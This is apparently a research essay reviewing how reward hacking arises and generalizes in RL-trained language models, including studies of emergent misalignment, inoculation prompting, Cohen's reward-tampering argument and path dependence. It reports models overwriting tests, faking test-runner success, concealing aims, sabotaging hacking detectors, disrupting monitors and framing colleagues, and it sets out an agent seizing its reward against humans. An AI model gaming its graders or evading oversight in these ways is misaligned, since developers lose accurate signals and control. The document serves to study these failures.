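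The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, adds up transfers linearly, and assumes that getting better at one way of doing a task does not improve the other. One reader objected that it also fails to account for the extra reasoning involved. The model trains on all environments at once, so it has no first episode. The author tried a curriculum of increasingly difficult environments and found qualitatively similar conclusions, but did not present the results. The author suggests testing the model with small training runs in which experimenters set the skill gap and starting propensity.

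### Experiments with imperfect graders

Many experimenters imitate grader errors by flipping scores at random. Rad and colleagues predict the outcome from a single number:

$J$ = share of correct answers that the grader accepts − share of wrong answers that it accepts

If $J$ is positive, the model should still improve, but more slowly than with a perfect grader; at $J = 0.5$ it needs about twice as many steps. If $J$ is negative, it should get worse. Their runs on Python tasks switched from improvement to decline at $J = 0$, as predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in a model with 8 billion parameters, which lost less than one percentage point of reward at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

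These results provide little evidence about targets. The model can neither cause nor avoid a random error, such as the scoring machine crashing and recording a zero, so the error gives no candidate target an advantage over another. A high average $J$ can also be misleading. In the leap-year task, the grader rejects the correct rule and accepts the special case, so $J$ is −1 on that task even if it is close to 1 over the whole of training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that a model that also set its own tasks could collapse at 40% noise even though $J$ was still positive, because bad scores changed which tasks it set next.

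Wrong answer keys are more systematic, since the grader rewards the same wrong answer every time. Evidence on how much harm they do is mixed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), replacing up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistakes made little difference in most settings. Beyond that, the effect depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models already did worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view and reports that five supposedly better algorithms did no better than GRPO on wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that GRPO lost an average of 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect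 Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) devised ways to correct the updates for a grader's error rates, but Gupta and Joshi report that one of these corrections failed on systematic mistakes like these.

Grader errors that a model can trigger at will are the most relevant to the argument, because they let the model get reward without doing the task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached. When it was "python", they began to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a sound grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

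Egashira and colleagues then tried many short phrases as triggers. The result depended on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common but died out if they were rare, even though the grader would have rewarded them every time.

That last finding seems to contradict the toy model, in which any exploit with a positive gain eventually spreads. A plausible explanation is that the gain shrinks during training. These models began with about 20% of the sums right and could reach 90% with a sound grader. An exploit that always scores 1 therefore beats honest attempts by an average of 0.8 at the start but only 0.1 at the end, and a rare exploit may not spread before honest attempts score nearly as well. If so, timing matters, because a model is more likely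 to learn to exploit the same grader error early in training, when it can't yet do the task, than late. Gupta and Joshi describe a related finding, in which models that could overwrite their evaluator learned to do so most readily when honest reward was scarce.

Other experiments in their review show both the influence of the starting propensity and its limits. In one, experimenters first trained six models to imitate worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without this preparation, two of eight models learned to hack, but their real performance only stopped improving. The examples seem to have made hacking more damaging in the models that took it up, but the other four models trained on them hacked little or not at all. In another experiment, a judge model had eight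 built-in biases. Models in training found six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

Even persistent grader errors sometimes have little effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks with two different sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and wrongly accepted many programs, while the other had about a hundred tests per task. After 400 steps, the two groups differed by only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives, passing the original tests but failing the larger set, rose only slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%, even though nearly half of those programs were actually wrong. The rest failed mostly because of faults in the larger set.

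This is probably because the original tests were too lenient, whereas the test for 1900 accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. A lenient test accepts some wrong programs as well as correct ones, so they get the same score and $g$ is zero for any agent that can solve the task. The same program can pass the tests and solve the problem, so strictly speaking there is no divergence. Zhang also found no signs of deliberate hacking. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, much as an agent that forgot the century rule would pass the faulty leap-year test without aiming to.

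Lenient tests do reinforce incorrect programs when the model fails to find a correct solution. In 12% to 14% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive reinforcement went to false positives. Yet their share didn't grow, at least in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a few hundred steps, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale.

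### One episode or a run of them

A single faulty episode can do very little by itself to a model that rarely exploits faults. Suppose an agent that adds the special case in 1% of attempts does so once in 16 attempts at its first faulty test. With an arbitrarily chosen learning rate of 1 in the toy model, group normalization moves the log-odds by 0.24 and raises the chance of exploiting from 1% to about 1.3%. This assumes that the update includes only that task. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, each update combined 64 questions, which would dilute the effect to a few thousandths of a percentage point. A real network has no single parameter that sets the chance of exploiting, and one update may spread to related behaviour in ways the toy model ignores, but it would have to spread very far for one episode to be decisive.

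A run of faulty episodes that all reward the same exploit differs from a single error because each success makes the next more likely. Chance can then determine which behaviour comes to dominate. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this with an imaginary model that can fail at a task (reward 0), attempt it faithfully (average reward 0.8) or hack it (reward 1). With small groups and large steps, copies that began from the same point often ended far apart, some mostly faithful and others mostly hacking, depending on what they happened to sample in the first few steps. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced the spread, as one would expect from Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which the random part of each update shrinks with the square root of the group's size.

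Something similar happens in real models. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics problems, all with the same flawed judge. Five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted, and were entrenched within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. The starting model evidently did not determine the outcome, at least over the length of training tested.

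Runs that diverge early may still converge with more training. In the version of Geodesic's model without sampling luck, a copy with a low initial chance of hacking first learned to do the task faithfully, then turned to hacking as training went on because hacking earned a reward of 1 instead of 0.8. The models that could overwrite their evaluator followed a similar path. Their early attempts at hacking failed, and they stopped trying for a while before finding a way that worked. One of them ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts, although its first experiences had all discouraged hacking.

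## What a model learns from a divergence

The first divergences can decide what a model pursues only if they can push it towards either reward or the intended outcome. If every divergence pushed it towards reward, developers could delay that push but not choose its direction.

### Whether reinforcement always favours reward

When the test for 1900 is wrong, the update reinforces the special case. Developers can repair the test so that the correct rule scores 1, but then the same action earns the delivered reward and achieves the intended outcome, so the episode no longer separates them. In any episode that does separate them, the update reinforces the action that earns the delivered reward. This follows from the definition of delivered reward, so developers can't change it by choosing different episodes.

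That part of the objection is correct. However, a model acts on apparent reward, and developers can make apparent reward conflict with the intended outcome while actually rewarding that outcome. Suppose they leave the wrong test for 1900 where the agent can read it, but set the score with hidden tests that apply the century rule correctly. The task looks the same as before, and the special case still seems to be the way to score 1, but the special case now scores 0 and the correct rule scores 1. Two episodes that look identical to the agent can therefore push it in opposite directions, as a branching comparison requires.

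Developers can only use hidden tests where they know the right answer and can check it. The method also depends on the agent not expecting the tests. An agent that has lost reward to hidden tests a few times has reason to expect them, so its apparent reward changes. "Write what the hidden tests accept" then fits its past rewards as well as "solve the user's problem" does. These two aims conflict only where the hidden tests are also wrong, and in those cases the update again favours pursuing reward. If this reasoning is right, such episodes are most useful the first few times, which would make early divergences more important than later ones. But an agent whose pretraining data described hidden tests may expect them from the start.

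### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a stronger conclusion with a different argument. It considers an idealized agent that infers its goal from the rewards it observes, and argues that the agent would itself create a divergence between reward and intended outcome.

Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a computer passes the number the camera sees to the agent as its reward. On the *distal* hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit everything the agent has experienced. To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows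 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 1. The agent gets 1, and no result could have refuted the proximal hypothesis in favour of the distal one, because only the camera's number reaches the agent.

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen goes through the first five in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The sixth appears in a short article for general readers, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

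1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty. If it will be acting for a long time and can cheaply tell two plausible hypotheses apart, it does so.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. The experiment costs little.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward against interference.
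6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the experiment with the paper and then maximize the number the camera records. The last two imply that such an agent would be incompatible with human survival, since it could always use more energy to protect the camera. Only the first four bear on whether a first divergence could lead an agent to pursue either the reward or the intended outcome. If they hold, the developers' choice of early episodes has no lasting effect, because the agent will eventually run the experiment and pursue the number from then on.

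Cohen thinks the assumptions can fail. He has designed an agent that violates the second one. He also thinks the third fails for a chess program, since "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game. In an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail for very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the problem, deliberately erring on the side of optimism. He gives a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of these agents, and a 10% chance that the first fails for at least 5%.

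Cohen's critics reject the first assumption, arguing that an agent won't theorize about the source of its reward unless it is trying to maximize reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only by working out what earns points in the current game and then doing that, which he regards as deliberately optimizing reward. He argues that once the agent found that this works in games, it would at least consider the same strategy elsewhere. He grants that an agent could become superhuman at chess just by trying to win.

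The video games show that some tasks require an agent to learn from its score what counts as success. They are weaker evidence about other tasks. A coding agent can read what the user wants in its instructions, so it doesn't have to discover this from rewards. A language model also never observes its score in the usual kind of training. The algorithm uses the score to update the model's weights after the episode ends, so tampering with the grader would change the weights but give the agent no result to reason about in the next episode. Agents that get feedback during an episode, or that keep a memory of earlier ones, are closer to the agent in Cohen's argument.

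### Why punishing an exploit does not settle the matter

One of the hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen whether developers could put the paper in front of the camera themselves during training and tell the agent that the resulting reward didn't count. Cohen answered that the proximal hypothesis would need only a small amendment to account for this. If the developers cancel a reward by pressing a button, for example, the agent can assume that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought that enough interventions like this might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and said he would like people to investigate this.

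Punishing a coding agent's exploits has a similar weakness. Suppose a hidden test catches the special case for 1900, and the agent's code scores 0. The agent would write the correct rule whether its goal were "do what the developers intended" or "avoid exploits that get caught", so the episode does not change the odds between the two. Further punishments don't help, because a grader can only punish the exploits it detects.

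The two lessons do recommend different actions when the agent expects to get away with an exploit. Let $q$ be the chance that the grader catches an exploit, and $h$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If an undetected exploit scores 1 and a detected one scores 0, an agent that only avoids being caught will prefer the exploit whenever

$1 - q > h$

If $q$ is 0.7, the exploit earns 0.3 on average. This agent therefore works honestly on an easy task, where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, and cheats on a hard one, where they succeed 10% of the time. An agent that had learned to do what was intended would work honestly on both. Developers could look for this difference in tests that do not update the model. But if they then punish the cheating they find, the same problem returns, because the agent may learn only that it is more likely to be caught on hard tasks than it had seemed.

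The model may still learn the simpler lesson, never to exploit anything, because following it doesn't require predicting what a grader will notice. This advantage is smaller if the model already predicts graders well for other reasons, as a capable coding agent probably does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected hacks with other remedies in Qwen3-4B, a small language model that could overwrite the tests in its coding tasks. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained where hacking was impossible. That is useful to developers, but it doesn't show which lesson a model learned, since one that avoids only the exploits a grader will notice would also perform well for as long as the detector works.

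### What a rewarded exploit can teach

A rewarded exploit is ambiguous in more ways. When the special case for 1900 scores 1, the agent could learn to seek reward. It could also learn that the developers wanted the special case. That would not be foolish, since Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older program, and a user may want code that does the same. The agent could learn a narrow habit of adding special cases when a test fails. Or it could learn that it is the sort of model that cheats.

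All four lessons fit the episode, but they lead to different behaviour later:

| Lesson | A flawed grader in a new kind of task | The developers clearly forbid the exploit | A situation with no grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek reward | Exploits it if that seems to pay | Still exploits if it expects reward | Little change |
| The developers wanted this | Exploits it only if they would seem to approve | Stops | Little change |
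| Do this in this kind of task | Little change | May continue out of habit | Little change |
| I am a model that cheats | Exploits it | May well continue | May misbehave in other ways |

The reward alone does not determine which of these lessons the agent learns, because it is 1 in every case. The lesson could also depend on what the agent was reasoning about when it added the special case, what its instructions said, and what it already associated with cheating. Developers who want to choose the first divergences would then have to consider how the agent interprets them as well as which action is rewarded.

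### Reward hacking and broader misalignment at Anthropic

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the most striking evidence for the last lesson in the table. The team gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where these cheats worked.

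The UK AI Security Institute later reproduced the experiment with open models. Its paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the three tricks. The model can return an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with, end the program with a success code before the tests run, or write a file that makes the testing software report every test as passed.

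MacDiarmid and colleagues measured misalignment with six evaluations unrelated to passing tests. These included questions about the model's goals and opportunities to frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system. Misalignment rose sharply on all six when the model learned to hack. When asked simple questions about its goals, the model reasoned about concealing its real aims about half the time. It also tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts when the experimenters asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking. The synthetic documents about hacking had not raised the average misalignment score on their own, so the rise came with learning to hack.

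No one had rewarded the model for any of this. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", which would require it to regard hacking as bad and itself as the one doing it. A narrow coding habit doesn't explain the behavior, and neither does a belief that the developers approved. A reward-seeker might have a reason to weaken a hacking detector, but it would gain nothing by framing a colleague.

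MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by adding a line to the training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable or even helpful. The model still learned to hack, at rates above 99%, but its final misalignment was 75–90% lower. The tasks and the rewarded tricks were the same as before, so the model presumably learned something different from them, since hacking with permission is no evidence that it is a bad model.

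This is the best evidence that a rewarded exploit can generalize in very different ways. Its main limitation for the argument about first divergences is that the permission was in place throughout training. The experimenters did not give one copy permission for only its first few hacks and then train all the copies identically, so the result doesn't show that the first interpretation lasts. They also found that ordinary safety training could make a misaligned model behave well in conversation while it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

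### How inoculation prompting works, and how well

*Inoculation prompting* means telling a model during training that an undesired behaviour is allowed, or asking for it outright. The idea is that a model that misbehaves when prompted to is less likely to learn to misbehave unprompted. Developers leave the prompt out when they deploy the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on Python problems whose example solutions all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They inoculated some copies with an instruction asking for code that would pass only that test, and gave the others an ordinary request. When all the copies later received ordinary requests, the inoculated ones cheated less and wrote more correct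 programs. With two of the four instructions tried, they did better than the model had before training, although every example they had learned from was a cheat. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

Small differences in wording could have large effects. In a mathematics task where experimenters wanted to keep the model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected against it better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the model had never learned to follow instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat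 before training.

In preliminary experiments, the protection from inoculation sometimes weakened with more training. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

A model can also retain the bad behaviour without showing it by default. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code while the prompt described the model as malicious and evil. Afterwards, the models behaved well with no system prompt, but they became broadly misaligned when the prompt was "You are evil", and to some degree even when it was "You write insecure code". They had evidently learned to misbehave in particular contexts. If so, permitting an exploit during training ties it to the context in which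 it was permitted, and its later effects depend on how closely new situations resemble that context.

The reproduction with open models gave less encouraging results. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-7B, with six messages about hacking, ranging from prohibition to encouragement. It learned to hack under all of them, and fastest with encouragement. But on two evaluations, which tested whether it would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. Most of these open models showed little misalignment to begin with, so inoculation had less to remove. The result is still evidence that permitting hacking is not a reliable way to choose what a model learns.

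### Hacking without broad misalignment

In the rest of the reproduction, the models learned to hack fairly consistently, but their misalignment was uneven. One Olmo-7B run that had learned about the tricks from synthetic documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions. A second run with a different random seed framed a colleague in 39% of trials. In two of the four models, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misalignment in the open models may therefore have come from the documents rather than from rewarded hacking.

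Some runs in the reproduction penalized the model for drifting too far from the starting model. In those runs, the model often kept reasoning in writing about how to solve the problem honestly and then cheated in its answer. Models trained without the penalty reasoned more openly about the hack and ended up more misaligned. This may be because a model that cheats without thinking about cheating has only memorized a trick. Golechha and colleagues suggest this cautiously, since they have not repeated the comparison with enough random seeds.

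Yudelson and Ivanov reported a more direct challenge in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026). They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders. They did not tell the models about the exploits in documents or prompts, so the models had to find them during training. GPT-OSS-120b found many, including overwriting tests, reading the expected answers from files, and replacing the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote something like "let's cheat" before using an exploit.

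The trained models also hacked more in tasks they had not been trained on, including a chess environment where they could cheat against a strong opponent. But they showed almost no broader misalignment. They gave misaligned answers to the standard open-ended questions around 1% of the time, and their scores on Anthropic's six evaluations were close to zero. The one exception was Kimi K2.5, which sometimes disrupted a monitor, but it had also done this before training. GPT-OSS-120b had repeatedly described its own behaviour as cheating without becoming broadly misaligned. So open reasoning about cheating is not enough to produce the broader misalignment that Anthropic found.

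The models did well in situations like those in training but often missed easy opportunities to game their reward elsewhere, so they did not become thorough reward-seekers either. Yudelson and Ivanov would have expected thorough reward-seekers to make similar gains wherever they could game their reward. In one maze task, a model could have searched the file system and found the function that calculated its reward. The models usually did not look, but on the few occasions when one found the function, it exploited it successfully. The models rarely searched for the source of their reward, which makes them very different from the curious agent that Cohen and colleagues describe.

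Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. That is closest to the narrow lesson in the table, though broader than a single habit. Golechha and colleagues, who used only three tricks in the earlier reproduction, predicted that a wider range would cause more misalignment, because a model could no longer memorize each trick and would have to learn something more general. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range and found less misalignment. They suggest that a few repeated tricks may encourage a model to see itself as a cheat, whereas many different ones may just teach it many different skills, but they admit that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

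The researchers do not take their result as evidence that reward hacking will be harmless in future models. Their training may have been too short or too focused on software to produce broad misalignment, and they had trouble finding good settings for Kimi K2.5. They can largely rule out that the two models are incapable of becoming broadly misaligned, because both did so after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code.

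*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) also used supervised fine-tuning. The models were trained to imitate conversations in which an assistant games the grading of small, mostly harmless tasks, many of which had nothing to do with computers. The models then hacked in more realistic settings. They also preferred graders who knew less, which suggests a fairly general interest in scoring well. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in unrelated ways.

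Imitation may be especially likely to teach a model what sort of character it is, because someone else has written the examples and the model learns to produce whatever that character would produce. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, and an exploit can grow out of reasoning it already does. This could explain why the same two models became broadly misaligned after training on examples of insecure code but not after being rewarded for hacking. It can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's models became misaligned through reinforcement learning, including when they knew about the tricks only from a prompt. If the difference is real, it matters here because the argument about first divergences is about reinforcement.

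OpenAI's results are closer to Yudelson and Ivanov's than to Anthropic's. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of the model o3-mini that had learned to hack its rewards scored 0% on the main misalignment test but sabotaged oversight more often than a version that had not. In another OpenAI investigation, quoted in a comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers found misaligned actions but no instance of a model taking on a misaligned persona. Another commenter claims that several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding hacks also failed. If so, the published results make the effect look more common than it is.

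Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to produce it deliberately by reversing inoculation. They told models in training that reward hacking was terrible and that they must never do it, but kept rewarding it. A model that hacks under these instructions is disobeying, so it should be more likely to conclude that it is bad. When they introduced the warning partway through training, the hacking rate dropped for a while and then recovered. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning, and their misalignment scores hardly changed. In the run for which they report results, the warning lasted about 50 steps and came after the model had learned to hack, so it may have been too late to affect how the model understood its exploits. Testing this would require giving one copy of the model the warning before its first successful hack and another copy the same warning afterwards.

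## Path dependence: when the order of experience matters

Step 3 of the argument is that the push from the first divergent episodes lasts. In the toy model of an agent that exploits faulty tests, the push doesn't last, because equal pushes in opposite directions cancel regardless of their order. Step 3 therefore holds only if early training changes how the model responds to later training.

### What path dependence means

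*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. The essay covers several properties, which Hebbar and Hubinger suspect occur together but which could also occur separately.

One sign of path dependence is variation across runs that differ only in their random seeds. Another is sensitivity to early interventions, such as a few special examples or a little human feedback near the start. A third is that training has distinct, stable end states. Suppose repeated runs produce two kinds of model with nothing in between. If both kinds are stable, further training undoes a small nudge towards the other kind, but a large enough nudge changes the model permanently.

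The argument about first divergences requires sensitivity and stability, but not variation across seeds. The CoinRun agents all ran to the right, but training on a few levels with a misplaced coin early enough might have made all of them pursue the coin permanently.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about how path-dependent training is. One offered to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, because training is so replicable. Another replied with the example of a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. If training penalizes large weights for about 100 steps and then drops the penalty, the network draws a boundary that persists for at least 5,000 more steps, even though an ordinary random start would almost never lead there. In a further comment, someone agreed that a deliberate nudge can do this but would not call it path dependence when all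 the ordinary runs end in the same place. Under either definition, a developer who chooses the first episodes in which reward and intended outcome diverge is giving a deliberate nudge.

There is some evidence that order alone can matter. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image networks fine-tuned to judge whether two shapes were the same. All the runs of a given network began from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the training examples varied. In two of the best setups, most of the five runs did well on three sets of unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse on all three. The change in order evidently led some runs to miss the general solution.

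Order seems to matter much less for performance on familiar kinds of data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined "lucky" seeds in networks that classify small photographs. The experimenters split the test photographs in half and checked whether runs that did unusually well on one half also did well on the other. After long training they hardly did, so the lucky runs' higher scores came mostly from which photographs happened to be in the test.

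Training does not always lead to a stable end state, either. Some of the models that Qin and colleagues trained never settled on one grammatical rule, so an early divergence could hardly have had a lasting effect on them.

### How one feature can starve another

One way for early learning to last is that it removes the pressure to learn anything else. With the loss function that most classifiers use, the push from each example is proportional to

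$1 - p$

where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives to the right answer. At 50% the push is 0.5, and at 99% it is 0.01. Once a network has learned one feature well enough to reach 99%, any other useful feature in the same examples gets only a fiftieth of the push it would have had at 50%.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*. In its example, a network could tell cats from dogs by the brightness of the pictures. The pictures also contained whiskers and other details, but brightness was the more frequent clue, and the network did not learn the rest.

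*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a simpler case with points on a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the experimenters moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't restore the curved boundary, and neither did several standard remedies, a different optimizer, or a different architecture.

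Something similar could happen to the coding agent. Suppose it first learns to aim at passing the visible tests. As long as the tests are sound, pursuing this aim also solves the user's problem. Once every attempt scores 1, subtracting the average score leaves zero, so the reward no longer changes the agent. Training then puts no pressure on the agent to develop a separate concern for the user's problem. Hebbar and Hubinger say that the feature learned earlier can "screen off" the need for another.

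Starvation protects an early lead only while the two aims coincide. If a solution that special-cases the visible tests fails the hidden ones and scores 0, the aim of passing the visible tests no longer explains the scores, and training again pushes the agent to learn something else. Starvation alone therefore can't make a target survive repeated contrary evidence, as long as the agent still sometimes tries the alternative.

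### A policy that generates its own data

Early learning can also last because a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training data. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety.

Mallen gives an example in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Early in training, an AI tries a reward hack, and the developers catch and penalize it a few times. The AI never tries the hack again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work.

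Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the same kind of trap in a much simpler setting. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The algorithm is *natural policy gradient*, which makes a larger adjustment when the agent picks an action it had considered unlikely. After the agent picks action $a$, its score for that action changes by

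$\alpha \, \dfrac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r(a)$ the reward, $\pi(a)$ the probability of the action and $b$ the *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward.

The experimenters set the baseline to −1. The worthless lever's reward of 0 is then 1 above the baseline, so each pull makes the agent more likely to pull it again. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended up on the worthless lever, with more failures at larger step sizes. Chung and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a bad update worsens the policy, and the worse policy then collects data that lead to further bad updates. They prove that an agent in this setup has a positive chance of pulling the wrong lever forever.

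A sensible baseline largely prevents this. In another of their experiments, the levers gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent initially chose the best one less than 1% of the time. With the baseline that minimizes noise in the updates, some runs settled on the 0.7 lever. When the baseline was the agent's current expected reward, all 15 runs moved towards the best lever, though slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this kind of baseline is guaranteed to reach the best action. The algorithms that subtract a group's average score use an estimate of the same quantity, so the coding agent is less likely to settle on a worse action than an agent with a badly chosen baseline.

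Whether a trap is permanent depends on how fast the agent stops trying alternatives, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent keeps choosing the same action, and at update $t$ its chance of trying something else is $1/t$. The chance that it has tried nothing else between updates 2 and $N$ is

$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) = \tfrac{1}{N}$

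which shrinks to zero, so sooner or later it tries something else. If the chance falls as $1/t^2$ instead, the corresponding product never drops below one half. Half of such agents would never try anything else again, however long they trained.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, call this speed the *committal rate* and prove that it involves a trade-off. Without outside information about which action is best, an algorithm that is certain to find it eventually can't shrink its remaining shortfall in reward faster than in proportion to $1/t$. An algorithm that learns faster than that has some chance of never finding the best action. Ordinary policy gradient is slow but finds the best action in the long run. Natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline is fast when it has exact information, but when it learns from sampled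 actions it can commit permanently to any action. Mei and colleagues describe it as the prototype for PPO, a widely used algorithm. Their proofs cover a single repeated decision with noise-free rewards, a much simpler setting than writing software.

These results confirm that a few early choices can permanently decide the outcome, but they also show that this depends on the algorithm and its settings, which developers can change. Chung and colleagues prove that the agent will find the best action if developers make sure it keeps trying every action often enough. In the coding example, though, the "best" action is whichever scores highest, so on a faulty test, thorough exploration would lead the agent to the exploit.

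A guarantee about the long run may also be irrelevant to a finite training run. Suppose early penalties reduce an agent's chance of trying an exploit to 1 in 100,000 attempts. If later training gives it 10,000 opportunities, there is about a 90% chance that it never tries the exploit again. With ten million opportunities, it would try it about a hundred times. The early penalties would determine the agent's behavior in the shorter run, but quite possibly not in the longer one. Real agents do sometimes return to an abandoned exploit, as did the model that gave up hacking after its first failures and later hacked in 99.9% of its attempts.

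The same cycle can preserve an exploit. If an agent adds a special case in every attempt and hidden tests catch them all, every attempt gets the same score. The agent then learns nothing from the penalty, because the data includes no honest attempt, which would have scored 1.

### Networks that stop learning

The effects of early experience can also last because the network has become worse at learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tendency to overfit the first interactions, which harms all later learning. In one experiment, an agent trained too heavily on its first experiences never recovered. In another, the data such an agent later collected were good enough to learn from, but the agent itself couldn't use them, so the problem was in the network rather than poor exploration.

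According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and now favour causes they can measure, such as units that no longer respond to any input and weights that have grown very large. This gives only weak support to the argument about first divergences, because a network that has lost its ability to adapt will keep whatever target it has at that point, which need not be the one the first divergences favoured.

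Early training can also affect language models in ways that appear only after further training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with and without early exposure to certain data performed alike after a second stage of training but differed substantially after a third.

### The case for ignoring order

Mallen's essay mainly develops the rival view that predictions can leave out the order of experience. Its *behavioral selection model* treats an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does. A pattern can be as narrow as "add a closing bracket after an opening one" or as broad as "do whatever earns reward". Training gives a pattern more influence when the actions it recommends score well. Predicting which patterns will govern the finished model therefore means estimating how strongly each would cause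 its own selection.

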